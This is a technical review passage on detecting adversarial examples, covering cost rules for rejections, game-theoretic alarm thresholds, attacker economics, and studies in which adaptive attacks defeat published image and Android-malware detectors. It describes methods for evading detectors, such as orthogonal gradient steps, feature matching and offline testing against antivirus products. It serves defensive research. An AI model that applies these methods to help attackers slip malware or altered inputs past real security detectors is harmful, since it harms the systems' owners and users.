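The choice of rule can greatly change how good a defence looks. Chen and colleagues tested an earlier defence called CCAT, which rejects inputs when the classifier's confidence is low, on handwritten digits with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. CCAT rejected only 1.82% of unaltered digits, and its robust risk was 24.5% when rejecting altered digits carried no penalty. But for 99.3% of the digits, it rejected at least one version in which no pixel had changed by more than 0.02. When they applied the full penalty for rejecting changes that small, CCAT's average loss rose from 0.245 to 0.994, almost the maximum.

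The rule for penalising rejections can also reverse the ranking of two defences. Chen and colleagues' defence rejects inputs that lie close to the boundary between two classes. At a budget of 0.3, with no penalty for rejecting altered digits, one version of it had a loss of 0.042, compared with 0.060 for a rival that used the same robust training method but rejected low-confidence inputs. Under the ramp rule with t = 2, their defence had the higher loss, 0.130 compared with 0.075, because it tends to reject larger changes and this ramp still penalises many of those rejections. A designer should therefore work out how much harm rejections would do in the intended application before comparing detectors.

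### Attackers who want a rejection

When rejections hurt users, an attacker can do harm by causing them. Biggio and colleagues call an attack that denies legitimate users access an availability violation, and one that gets a malicious input accepted an integrity violation. The loss that Chen and colleagues use covers both. For each image, the attacker causes either an accepted mistake, with a loss of 1, or a rejection, with the loss that the rule sets, whichever loss is greater.

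If a rejection is as harmful as a wrong answer, a detector can't help. The attacker then wins with any input that the classifier mislabels or the detector rejects. In the 100-input case, the classifier alone gives the attacker 20 winning inputs. Flagging 19 of them leaves the total at 20, since those 19 now cause rejections. If the detector also flags five of the 80 harmless inputs, the total rises to 25. Lowering the threshold leaves fewer undetected mistakes but gives the attacker more inputs that cause rejections.

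Whether an attacker would want a rejection depends on whose input is rejected. A spammer gains nothing when a filter rejects their email, and neither does a thief whose photo fails to unlock a phone. But someone who alters a road sign affects other people's cars, and may be satisfied if a rejection makes those cars stop.

Sending rejected inputs to a person or a second system can also give attackers new targets. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) considers systems that pass each query to one of several experts. An attacker can alter a query so that it goes to an expert likely to get it wrong. The attacker can also steer queries to an associate who is paid for each one, and so profit even if every answer is correct.

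### When being caught costs the attacker

A rejection can hurt the attacker too, by exposing them to prosecution or losing them an account. Suppose that a successful attack is worth 10 to the attacker, and being caught costs 4 and brings no reward. If the chance of passing the detector is q, the attacker's expected gain is:

10q − 4(1 − q) = 14q − 4

An attacker gains on average only if q is greater than 4/14, or about 29%. A detector that catches 95% of attempts gives the attacker an expected loss of 3.3, and even one that catches 75% gives an expected loss of 0.5. Both detectors would do badly in a worst-case test if each image had one undetected input that fooled the classifier, but they could still deter an attacker who can't tell which input that is.

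The result changes if the attacker keeps the reward after being caught. Dritsoula and colleagues assume this in their model and give the example of malicious phone apps, which may have earned money by the time an app store removes them. Under this assumption, the expected gain is 10 − 4(1 − q), which is never below 6, so attacking is always worthwhile. If the detector catches 95% of attempts, the penalty would have to be above 10/0.95, or about 10.5, to deter this attacker.

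*Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2002) uses a similar model for intrusions into a company's computers. The hacker gains a fixed benefit from breaking in. A hacker who is caught faces a fixed penalty, for prosecution and humiliation, plus an amount that grows with the expected damage. Staff investigate some users by hand, and a detector can help them decide whom to check. Adding the detector increases hacking under some conditions. When the detector raises no alarm, staff have less reason to check a user, so intrusions can become more common before checking is worth the cost.

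*The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* reaches the related conclusion that a company benefits from a detector only if the detection rate exceeds a critical value. That value depends on what the hacker stands to gain and lose. The benefit comes from deterring hackers rather than from better detection in itself.

Defenders rarely know what an attack is worth to the attacker, though this can determine whether a detector deters it. An attacker who values success at 100 instead of 10 needs a pass rate of only 4/104, or 3.8%, so a detector that catches 95% of attempts no longer deters them. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) models this uncertainty by assuming several types of attacker with different payoffs, where the defender knows only the probability of each type.

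### Testing inputs offline

All these calculations assume the attacker risks being caught on each attempt. An attacker with an exact copy of the detector can test inputs in private and submit only one that passes. The penalty of 4 then never applies, so raising it would make no difference. If 5% of candidates pass, the attacker needs 20 tries on average to find one, so an attack worth 10 has a positive expected payoff as long as each try subtracts less than 0.5.

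The penalty still partly deters an attacker whose copy is imperfect. The attacker whose copy was right 90% of the time had a 32% chance of passing, just above the 29% needed. The expected gain is 0.5, before accounting for the effort of producing about seven candidates. Raising the penalty from 4 to 5 would turn this gain into a loss. With a copy that is right 95% of the time, the chance of passing is 50% and the expected gain is 3, so the penalty would have to be much larger to cause a loss.

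Malware authors have paid for this kind of testing. The website AVCheck let criminals scan their files with many antivirus products before an attack. TechRadar's *FBI, Secret Service operation takes down AVCheck site used to test malware* reports that these scans did not alert the antivirus companies. In May 2025, police in several countries acted against AVCheck and related services. The press release *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, describes the seizure of four web domains and their server. The Record reported that Dutch police ranked AVCheck among the largest services of its kind.

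Closing such a service makes testing less convenient, but an attacker can still buy the antivirus products and run them on a disconnected computer. A defender who keeps the detector on a private server forces the attacker to build a substitute or test on the live system, where failed attempts can lead to a ban. The defender can also make the detector's decisions partly random, which Dritsoula and colleagues find is necessary in their game. An attacker with a copy of the detector can then work out the odds of passing, but still risks the penalty with every submission.

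## Setting the alarm threshold when attackers respond to it

A defender who partly randomizes a detector's decisions still has to choose the probabilities, and one who uses a fixed rule has to choose the threshold τ. Lowering τ shrinks the undetected set U(x) but causes more false alarms.

*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves a version of this trade-off for any two-class classifier. Enlarging the region of inputs that the system rejects, without changing the classifier, raises the error on normal inputs (counting rejections as errors) and lowers the error on altered inputs. This happens because the added region contains some normal inputs that the system used to label correctly and some altered ones that used to fool it.

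The proof compares the two regions against the same set of altered inputs. An attacker who adapts can move to whatever remains of U(x), so a lower threshold may give the defender more false alarms and no benefit.

### One million inputs

False alarms are a bigger problem when attacks are rare. Suppose a detector has a 1% false-positive rate and catches 90% of attacks. If it checks one million inputs, of which 100 are attacks, it raises 9,999 false alarms and 90 true ones, so only 0.9% of its alarms are real. Reviewing every alarm for five minutes would take about 840 hours.

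In general, if a share p of inputs are attacks, d is the detection rate and φ is the false-positive rate, then:

share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)φ)

When attacks are rare, the share of alarms that are real depends far more on φ than on d. Catching all 100 attacks would raise that share only to 1.0%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% and still catching 90 would raise it to 47%. However, the usual way to cut false positives is to raise τ, which widens the range of inputs an attacker can submit without raising an alarm. If attackers adapt so that the detector catches only nine of the 100 attacks at the original φ, the 9,999 false alarms remain and fewer than one alarm in 1,000 is real.

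### Why no fixed threshold is stable

Dritsoula and colleagues treat the choice of threshold as a move in a game. In their main example, each user has 100 chances to access a valuable server, and normal users access it 20 times on average. An attacker gains 1 per access and loses 120 if detected, but keeps the gains. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, plus 140 for each false alarm. One user in five is an attacker, so flagging every normal user would add 4 × 140 = 560 to the defender's loss per attacker.

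If the defender flags everyone with 32 or more accesses, attackers will stop at 31. If the defender then lowers the threshold to 31, attackers will stop at 30, and so on. Once attackers are down to 23, catching them would mean flagging 26% of normal users. Those false alarms would lose the defender 146 per attacker, but each detection is worth only 120, so the defender does better to flag nobody. Attackers then go back to 100 accesses and the cycle starts again.

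The game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone, but only if the defender picks the threshold at random. With these numbers, the formulas that Dritsoula and colleagues derive give each threshold from 24 to 100 a probability of 1/120. In the remaining 36% of cases, the defender flags nobody. Against this strategy, an attacker can make 23 accesses without risk. Each further access adds 1 to the gain and 1/120 to the chance of losing 120, so it is worth nothing on average.

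| Defender's rule | Attacker's best number of accesses | Attacker's average gain | Share of normal users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| Flag 24 or more | 23 | 23 | 18.9% |
| Flag 32 or more | 31 | 31 | 0.3% |
| Random threshold | Any from 23 to 100 | 23 | 0.45% |

The random threshold limits the attacker as much as a fixed threshold of 24 does, with about one-fortieth of the false alarms. It catches only about 2% of attackers, because in equilibrium most of them stay near 23 accesses, where the risk is low. The detector cuts the attacker's gain by more than three-quarters, but a tester who looked only at the detection rate would think it was useless.

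In equilibrium, attackers also randomise how many accesses they make. Above 23 accesses, they choose each number as often as normal users do, because the defender would gain by flagging any number that attackers chose more often.

Attackers have an advantage when attacks are rare. If only 100 users in a million were attackers and all the costs stayed the same, then according to the formulas an attacker could make 36 accesses without risk instead of 23.

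### Thresholds on the attacker's reward

Dritsoula and colleagues let the defender use any rule for which behaviours to flag (2¹⁰¹ rules in the server example) and proved that the defender does just as well choosing only among the 102 threshold rules. These thresholds apply to the attacker's reward, whereas most detectors apply them to a measure of how unusual an input looks. The defender doesn't need to flag an unusual action that is worthless to the attacker, because no attacker would choose it.

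They also used the game to ask whether a defender should pay for a second source of data. In a smaller example, the defender could count accesses to the server and also observe the proportion of a user's connections that failed, which tends to be high for people scanning a network for weaknesses. The extra data helped a lot while the attacker was unaware of it. Once both sides knew about it, it still helped the defender, but much less. A company that tests a new sensor on past attacks may therefore overestimate its value.

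### A limit on false alarms

The loss from each false alarm can be hard to estimate, and many organisations are instead limited by a fixed number of staff to investigate alarms. *Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection* (Petrova, Horak and colleagues, 2020) gives the defender a maximum false-positive rate φ. In its generalized classification game, the defender chooses the probability of inspecting each possible observation. The attacker sees these probabilities and picks the most profitable action, but earns its reward R only if the action goes undetected. Actions can be continuous, such as the size of an upload.

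If the defender can observe the attacker's action directly, the best rule has a simple form. To hold the attacker's expected gain to V, the defender needs (1 − inspection probability) × R ≤ V for every action, so the lowest sufficient probability is:

inspection probability = 1 − V/R, or 0 if R is less than V

With V = 50, the defender ignores actions worth 50 or less, inspects those worth 100 half the time, and those worth 200 three-quarters of the time. A computer can search for the lowest V that keeps false positives within φ.

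Often the defender can't observe the attacker's action directly. For example, an intruder might upload stolen files through an employee's Dropbox account, so that the defender sees only the total uploaded by both. Petrova and colleagues tried two methods for this harder case. One divides the possible observations into a grid and solves for the best inspection probability in each cell. The other trains a neural network by repeatedly finding the attacker's best response to the current rule and adjusting the rule against it.

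The grid method works well for one or two features but becomes impractical with more. With five features, the researchers could use only four steps per feature. With ten, the grid method did not finish within 24 hours, while the network took about 3.5 hours. In tests where the best possible rule was known, the attacker gained 6.46% more on average against the network than against that rule, even with 20 features. Against the grid method, the attacker's extra gain was already above 15% with five features.

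Training the network also produces many rules with different false-positive rates, and the defender can choose between them at random. If one rule has a 2% false-positive rate and limits the attacker's gain to 100, and another has an 8% rate and limits it to 40, choosing between them with a coin toss gives a 5% false-positive rate and an average gain of at most 70. The average can be lower than 70 because the attacker has to choose one action without knowing which rule applies.

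Petrova and colleagues then tested the network on 20,000 real queries to the DNS, the internet's address book. Intruders can smuggle data out of a company by hiding it in these queries. The detectors used three features of each group of queries. The researchers estimated the attacker's reward by multiplying two of those features, total length and total entropy (a measure of how random the text looks). They compared the network with four standard anomaly detectors, which flag unusual data, at a false-positive limit of 5%. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

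| Detector | Attacker's expected gain | Reward if undetected | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the game | 58.75 | 146.69 | 60% |
| Principal component analysis | 85.83 | 167.17 | 49% |
| Isolation forest | 86.74 | 217.94 | 60% |
| Nearest neighbours | 87.38 | 188.22 | 54% |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | 131.00 | 231.61 | 43% |

The network and the isolation forest each catch the attacker's best action 60% of the time, but the attacker gains 48% more against the isolation forest. The network forces the attacker to send less data, an effect that detection rates alone don't show.

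These results depend on the researchers' estimate of the attacker's reward, which they used to train the network but not the standard detectors. The 5% limit is also high, because it would allow about 50,000 false alarms in the million-input example. The limit held only approximately on new data. In artificial tests with three features and mixed activity, the false-positive rate averaged 5.54% for the network and 6.69% for the grid.

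### When longer observation does not help

The Neyman-Pearson approach fixes a limit on false positives and then minimises missed attacks. *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (Tondi, Merhav and Barni, 2018) applies it to an attacker who can change only a limited part of what the defender sees. The defender observes a sequence of n symbols and decides whether it came from a normal or a hostile source, using only how often each symbol occurs. The attacker can alter hostile sequences to hide them and normal ones to cause false alarms, so the false-positive limit has to hold under the worst allowed alteration of normal sequences.

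The limit is e^(−nλ), where n is the number of symbols in the sequence and λ is a positive constant, so it falls exponentially as the sequence gets longer. With λ = 0.01 and 1,000 symbols, it is about 0.005%, low enough that most alarms in the million-input example would be real if the detector still caught 90% of attacks.

Whether the detector can also catch attacks depends on how much the attacker can change. Suppose the normal source is a fair coin and the hostile one lands heads 60% of the time. In 1,000 tosses, the normal source gives about 500 heads and the hostile one about 600. An attacker who can alter 100 tosses of a hostile sequence can make it look normal. If the attacker can alter both kinds of sequence, 50 changes to each are enough, because both then have about 550 heads. Observing 10,000 tosses doesn't help if the attacker can still alter the same proportion. Tondi and colleagues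 work out which pairs of sources an attacker can make indistinguishable in this way. For those pairs, no detector of this kind can make both error rates fall exponentially as the number of observations, n, grows.

They also show that, for long sequences, one method of attack is the best response to every detector the defender could choose. An attacker who uses it doesn't need to know the threshold, so keeping the threshold secret gives the defender little protection. This differs from the server example, where an attacker who learned the day's threshold could stop just below it. The result assumes that each symbol is independent of the others, which isn't true of neighbouring pixels in a photograph.

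### Dividing false alarms between two image tests

In *Adversarial Example Detection Bayesian Game*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues apply game theory to adversarial images, using 10,000 photographs from ImageNet. Their defender runs two tests, and an image must pass both. The first adds noise to the image, removes the noise, and rejects the image if the classifier's answer changes. This works best against weak attacks, which only just fool the classifier. The second looks for statistical traces of tampering and works best against strong attacks, which leave more of them.

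The defender divides a false-positive budget between the tests, and the attacker chooses the attack's strength. With a 3% budget and the Carlini-Wagner attack, any fixed choice by one side gives the other a reason to change. In equilibrium, the defender gives the whole budget to the second test 67% of the time and to the first test the other 33%. The attacker uses moderate strengths, and the tests catch 36% of the attacks. They catch 85% of attacks that shift the positions of pixels instead of changing their values.

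These figures are for a defender who knows the method of attack. Zeng and colleagues also studied a Bayesian game, in which the defender knows only that the attacker uses one of four equally likely methods. Detection of the Carlini-Wagner attack fell from 36% to 20% in that game. In the million-input example, 20% detection with a 3% false-positive rate would give about 30,000 false alarms and 20 true ones. The tests caught fewer pixel-shifting attacks with a budget of 5% than with 4%, because the defender had divided the budget to suit all four methods.

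Even 20% is probably too optimistic against a fully adaptive attacker, because the attackers in this game only choose among five strengths of an existing method and never search for an image that passes both tests.

### When a defence is worth its cost

A defender can also choose not to deploy a defence at all. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier*, compare an ordinary model with a defended one much as Raff and colleagues do, but use each model's measured accuracy on attacks. Let Δacc be the accuracy that the defence loses on normal inputs and Δrob the accuracy it gains on attacks. If all mistakes cost the same and both models cost the same to run, the defence is worthwhile only when the share of inputs that an attacker can alter is greater than:

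Δacc / (Δacc + Δrob)

Using published results on CIFAR-10, Samsinger and colleagues found that one defence breaks even when attacks make up about 17% of inputs, and another at about 10%. For the second, a mild version was best between 10% and 30%, and the stronger version its designers recommended was best only above 30%. The researchers think the real share of attacks could be as low as 1%, though they have no data on this. Both defences train the classifier on adversarial examples and use no detector. Robust models have since improved, so the more recent leaderboard data gave a break-even point of about 7%.

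The formula also applies to a detector if a false alarm counts as a mistake. The detector in the million-input example loses one percentage point of accuracy on normal inputs and gains up to 90 on attacks, so it breaks even when attacks make up 1/91, or 1.1%, of inputs. Attacks make up only 0.01%, so the detector isn't worth deploying if a false alarm does as much harm as a successful attack. It prevents 90 attacks but raises 9,999 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more than 111 times as much harm as a false alarm. That may well be true of bank fraud but is unlikely for spam. If attackers adapt and detection falls to 20%, a successful attack has to do 500 times as much harm.

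The attackers in this model also weigh their reward against the penalty for failure and the cost of each attempt. Samsinger and colleagues expect penalties to be negligible in practice, so they think attackers will almost always attack as much as they can.

*On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues, 2024), a later study from the same group, uses measured computing costs for both sides and varies what the attacker knows. It finds that attacks with lower computing costs, including those that run only a few search steps, can be rational even if they succeed less often. It also finds that defenders should hide as much of their system as possible. Secrecy can therefore help, but a defender shouldn't rely on it.

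### Wrong costs, repeated draws and many features

Choosing the probabilities for a randomised threshold requires knowing what each side stands to gain and lose. Suppose the defender in the server example uses the probabilities above, but a detection actually makes the attacker lose only 60 and the defender gain only 60. The attacker then does best by making all 100 accesses. The defender detects this 64% of the time, but the attacker still gains 61.5 on average instead of 23. A defender who knew the true figure could have limited the average gain to 40 by drawing the threshold uniformly from 41 to 100.

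*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, a later paper involving one of the same researchers, shows that thresholds still describe every equilibrium when the defender is unsure of the attacker's payoffs, though they no longer apply to a single known reward. It also gives a training method that provably comes close to the best rule without listing every possible input, but the method is tested only in simulations.

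Even if the costs are right, the two sides may not settle into equilibrium. Samsinger and colleagues doubt that mixed equilibria matter much in practice, because a small change in the probabilities one side uses makes the other switch entirely to one option. Dritsoula and colleagues answer a similar worry by noting that the defender's random rule also minimises the worst loss an attacker could cause. The defender can therefore use it without predicting what attackers will do, provided the costs are right.

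The random draw also has to stay secret until the attacker has acted. An attacker who runs the detector on their own computer may be able to see each draw, and would then face an ordinary fixed threshold. Retrying can also help the attacker. If a rule flags an input 60% of the time, with a fresh draw for each submission, an attacker who can retry freely has a 92% chance of getting it through within five attempts. But if one alarm ends the attack, an attacker who needs to get five such inputs through has a 1% chance. Games with a single move don't distinguish between these two cases.

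These methods are hardest to apply to images. The server example has one feature and the DNS test has three, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. Better computing methods may partly solve the problem of size, but the attacker's reward is also harder to observe with images. A defender can estimate how much data an upload contains and inspect large uploads more often. An altered image is valuable to the attacker only if the classifier mislabels it, which the defender can't determine without knowing the correct label.

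## Testing the detector against an attacker who knows it

To test a detector against an adaptive attacker, a tester has to search the undetected set U(x) for an input that the classifier mislabels. A common shortcut is to run an existing attack on the classifier alone and count how many of the resulting inputs the detector flags, but this only measures how well the detector catches an oblivious attacker.

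According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the tester should build the adaptive attack after the defender has fully specified the defence. If the defender then changes anything, the tester needs a new attack.

Recent papers on detectors often report both kinds of test. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests a detector on five standard attacks, four of them absent from its training, and adds a test that takes the detector into account. *GraphRectify* (2026) attacks the classifier and detector together in its final evaluation. Catching unfamiliar attacks is useful, but those attacks are still oblivious if they target only the classifier.

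### The constrained problem

Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to give a particular wrong label t. The problem is then:

find x′ ∈ A(x) such that f(x′) = t and g(x′) ≤ τ

Without a detector, projected gradient descent (PGD) solves this problem well. Each step lowers a loss L(x′) that is smaller when the classifier favours t more strongly. If a step goes outside the perturbation budget, the attacker moves x′ back to the nearest allowed input. For an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker does this by clipping each number in x′ to within ε of its original value.

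A detector adds a second condition that depends on x′ in a complicated way, and there is no similarly easy method for moving x′ back to the nearest input that the detector accepts. Bryniarski and colleagues explain that researchers therefore usually combine the two conditions into a weighted sum:

minimise L(x′) + λg(x′) over x′ ∈ A(x)

The weight λ sets how much a lower detector score counts compared with a lower classifier loss. This version is a relaxation, which replaces strict conditions with a weighted sum that the attacker minimises. A very good score on one condition can offset a failure on the other.

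For example, suppose an attacker has three allowed inputs. To keep the numbers simple, we shift both scores so that each condition is met when its score is zero or less.

| Input | Classifier score | Detector score | Sum with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 1 | −3 |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| C | 1 | −4 | −3 |

Only B meets both conditions, but it has the highest sum. No weight λ makes B's sum the lowest, because it is lower than A's only if λ is above 2.33 and lower than C's only if λ is below 0.43. A tester could therefore try every weight, never find B, and wrongly conclude that the detector protects this image.

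Bryniarski and colleagues call this problem perturbation waste, because the attacker uses up the perturbation budget satisfying one condition by a wide margin while the other still fails. Even when a suitable weight exists, the tester doesn't know it in advance, and a weight that works near the end of the search may push it in the wrong direction at the start.

One partial remedy is to count negative scores as zero, so that exceeding a condition earns no credit. With λ = 1, the sums in the table then become 1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C, so B has the lowest sum. Carlini and Wagner capped the detector's part of the loss this way in one of their 2017 attacks. The search can still get stuck if lowering one score tends to raise the other.

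### Steps that do not undo each other

Bryniarski and colleagues proposed two methods in 2021 that avoid the weighted sum. In selective gradient descent, each step works on only one condition. The step lowers L if the classifier doesn't yet output t, and lowers g if it does.

The drawback is that the two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, so each step undoes much of the one before. Orthogonal projected gradient descent deals with this by removing the part of each step that would change the other score. If a is the gradient of the score the attacker wants to lower and b is the gradient of the other score, the attacker uses:

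a⊥ = a − (a·b / b·b) b

Here a·b is the sum of the products of matching entries. The result, a⊥, is at right angles to b, so a small step along a⊥ barely changes the other score.

In a two-pixel example, the classifier loss has gradient a = (2, 1) and the detector score has gradient b = (−1, 0). Changing the pixels by (−0.2, −0.1), directly against a, lowers the classifier loss by about 0.5 but raises the detector score by about 0.2. The formula gives a⊥ = (0, 1). Changing the pixels by (0, −0.1), against a⊥, lowers the loss by only 0.1, but the detector score stays the same.

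This works only for small steps, because the gradients change as the image changes. If the two gradients are exactly opposite, a⊥ is zero and the method has no direction to move in, but in an image with thousands of numbers, some direction usually remains.

Both the newer methods and the weighted sum are still in use. *GeoDetect* (2026) tests its detector with selective gradient descent. *USAD* (2026) subtracts the detector's statistic from the classifier's loss, without an adjustable weight. Surviving this second attack is weaker evidence of robustness, because a different weight or method might have succeeded.

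### Ten detectors tested in 2017

Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose detecting adversarial examples. Three used a second neural network, or an extra class in the original one, to recognise attacks. Three used principal component analysis (PCA), which breaks data into patterns ranked by how much of the data's variation each explains. Two used other statistical tests, and two checked whether the classifier's answer stayed the same when the input was blurred or the network was randomly changed.

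The researchers tested the detectors on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. They measured the average ℓ2 distance an attacker had to move an image for it to receive a chosen wrong label and get past the detector. A useful detector should make this distance much larger. With no detector, the average distance for MNIST was 2.05.

| What the detector does | Distance on MNIST | Effect on CIFAR-10 |
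|---|---|---|
| Adds an "adversarial" class to the classifier | 2.26 | Distance rose by less than 5% |
| Uses a second network to examine the image | 2.31 | Distance rose by less than 5% |
| Uses a second network to examine the classifier's internal values | Not reported | Distance rose from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Compares internal values with those of normal images | 3.81 | No protection |
| Checks whether random changes to the network alter its answer | 3.68 | Distance rose about fivefold, to 1.1 |
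| Blurs the image | No increase | Not reported |

The third detector in the table, built by Metzen and colleagues, caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that still ignored the detector, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, with a false-positive rate of 28%. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even against an oblivious attacker. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten because the designers had not released their code, so some differences may come from the rebuilding.

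The other four detectors did no better. One PCA method seemed to work on MNIST because the border pixels of a normal digit are nearly always black, while standard attacks change them slightly. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving the border alone. On CIFAR-10, the method found no difference between normal and altered images. Another PCA method limited the classifier to the most important patterns, but the resulting classifier was easier to fool than an ordinary unprotected image network. The third detector caught 62% of oblivious attacks on MNIST at its first stage, with a false-positive rate of 37%. The fourth compared whole sets of images and could not distinguish 10,000 altered CIFAR-10 images from normal ones.

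A weak attack can make a detector look stronger than it is. One example is the detector that makes random changes to the network. Carlini and Wagner first combined the classifier and detector into one function and attacked that, but the detector still caught 60% of the results. Its score varied on such a different scale from the classifier's that no fixed weight suited both. They then sampled several randomised copies of the network and searched for an image that all the copies mislabelled in the same way. This succeeded 98% of the time.

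"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" judged the dropout uncertainty detector to be the only one of the ten that was not completely broken. It forced attackers to make much larger changes, although people still could not see them in the CIFAR-10 images. The density method, which compares internal values with those of normal images, did slightly better on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the adversarial examples looked more normal to it than the original images did.

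Keeping the trained detector secret gave little protection. An attacker who trained a substitute on different data succeeded against the extra-class method 98% of the time on MNIST. The average distance was 5.3, compared with 5.1 for the same kind of attack on a classifier with no detector.

### Combining weak detectors

If each detector misses different attacks, using several together might leave the attacker few undetected inputs. An input has to pass every detector, so the combined undetected set is the intersection of the individual undetected sets. Also in 2017, *Adversarial Example Defenses*, by He, Wei and colleagues, tested this idea by combining three of the ten detectors on CIFAR-10 and rejecting any image that at least one flagged.

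The attacker still succeeded on every image. The average distance rose from 0.11 with no detectors to 0.18 with all three, but people still could not see the changes. To find out why, the researchers built attacks against one detector at a time and checked how often each attack also got past the other two.

| Attack built to evade | Also evaded the network examining the image | Also evaded the network examining internal values | Also evaded the density method |
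|---|---|---|---|
| Network examining the image | – | 43% | 96% |
| Network examining internal values | 51% | – | 92% |
| Density method | 21% | 18% | – |

The sets of inputs that the three detectors miss overlap considerably, even though nobody aimed these attacks at the second detector. An attacker who targets all three detectors at once can search directly for inputs that they all miss. Combining detectors can also raise the false-positive rate. Three detectors that each reject 5% of normal images could together reject up to 15%.

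He and colleagues also tested feature squeezing, a defence whose parts were designed to work together. It makes one copy of the image with fewer colours and another with smoothed pixels, then rejects the image if the classifier's outputs differ too much. On MNIST, the attacker had to change the image by an average distance of 4.76, compared with 3.86 when the defence only reduced the colours and 1.38 with no defence.

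On CIFAR-10, attacking the combined defence required a distance of 0.601, compared with 0.945 for colour reduction alone. An image that gets nearly the same wrong answer in all three versions should usually fool the classifier after colour reduction too, so the search against colour reduction alone probably missed a smaller attack. Distances measured this way are upper bounds on the size of the smallest successful attack.

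### Thirteen defences re-examined in 2020

By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included some kind of adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues selected thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and bypassed all of them. Five included a detector. The table compares the designers' results with the new ones for image attacks. Where an attack has a budget, it is 8/255, the usual one for CIFAR-10.

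| How the detector works | Designers' test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Checks how class scores react to noise | 71.4% of attacks detected | None detected |
| Uses a separate detector for each class | 30% accuracy under attack | 11% accuracy |
| Looks for unusual class probabilities from a generative model | Attacks failed even with large changes | 1% accuracy |
| Checks reaction to noise and distance to the nearest attack | Appeared robust | Under 1% accuracy, no attacks detected |
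| Checks whether part of a speech recording gives a consistent transcript | Low success even with unlimited changes | Every attack succeeded |

The first detector adds noise to an image and compares the class scores before and after. It relies on standard attacks producing images whose scores respond unusually to noise. Some attacks stop as soon as the label changes, so a little noise changes it back. PGD continues until the classifier is abnormally confident in the wrong label. Both kinds of image are easy to recognise, but an attacker doesn't have to produce either.

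Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a normal image from another class and altered the attack image until its class scores matched. The detector then caught 17% of attacks, and none when they also averaged over the random noise during the search. This technique, called feature matching, is useful against many detectors because any statistic computed from the matched values will resemble a normal image's.

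According to the longer version of *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), the designers of the second detector seemed to have done everything right, and the researchers attacking it at first expected it to hold. The system classifies the image, then uses only the detector for the predicted class. The designers' attack tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong classes, which used up the perturbation budget unnecessarily. The new attack chose one wrong class, fooled the classifier into predicting it, and then tried to fool that class's detector. Repeating this for every wrong class and keeping the best result reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

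Designers of twelve of the thirteen defences replied to the researchers and confirmed the results. Most of the techniques that broke the defences were already well known, so the designers could have used them in their own tests.

### Four detectors re-tested in 2021

Bryniarski and colleagues used their selective and orthogonal methods on four detectors that nobody had yet broken. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave a randomly chosen wrong label and the detector accepted the image. The table shows success rates with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 and a false-positive rate of 5% for the new attacks.

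| What the detector looks for | Designers' test | Selective method | Orthogonal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs that an attack used a deliberately planted weakness | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Unusual values in the classifier's dense layers | At most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
| Disagreement with a second classifier that transforms the image | At most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Unusual relationships between neighbouring pixels | 3% | Not run | 98.8% |

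With a larger budget of about 8/255, the attacks succeeded every time at the same false-positive rate. Even with the threshold lowered until the detectors rejected half of all normal images, the best attack still succeeded between 62% and 98% of the time, depending on the detector.

The selective method did far better than the orthogonal one against the second detector, so a tester should run both. Bryniarski and colleagues also warn against applying their method without first studying the defence. For the last detector, they replaced the final stage with a small neural network, so that result is better evidence against the pixel measurements than against the detector as published.

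### Malware with fixed features and a detector

In malware detection, the attacker has to satisfy the format limits and the detector at the same time. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, tested eight models that classify Android apps. Each app has 10,000 features, recorded as 1 if the app has a certain permission, component or piece of code and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker wants to change as few of them as possible:

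minimise the number of changed features, such that f(x′) = benign, g(x′) ≤ τ and every feature is 0 or 1

Gradient descent tends to produce values such as 0.3, which no app can have, and simply rounding them can undo the attack. An alternative is to make the largest proposed changes first, one at a time, and stop as soon as the altered app succeeds. Against the strongest defence, one standard attack succeeded 36.82% of the time with this method, compared with 8.25% with the next-best rounding method. Handling the format limits poorly can therefore make a defence look much stronger than it is.

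They then built a new attack that takes these limits into account throughout the search. The table's second column shows its success rate when it ignores the detector and can change any number of features. The remaining columns show its success rate when it targets the whole defence.

| Defence | Ignores detector | Up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | – | 94.75% | 100% | 100% |
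| Density detector | 91.75% | 93.07% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense-layer detector | 94.17% | 91.20% | 100% | 100% |
| Extra "adversarial" class | 61.37% | 97.45% | 100% | 100% |
| Separate detector network | 97.91% | 94.75% | 100% | 100% |
| PAD-SMA: classifier and detector trained on attacks | 3.32% | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% |
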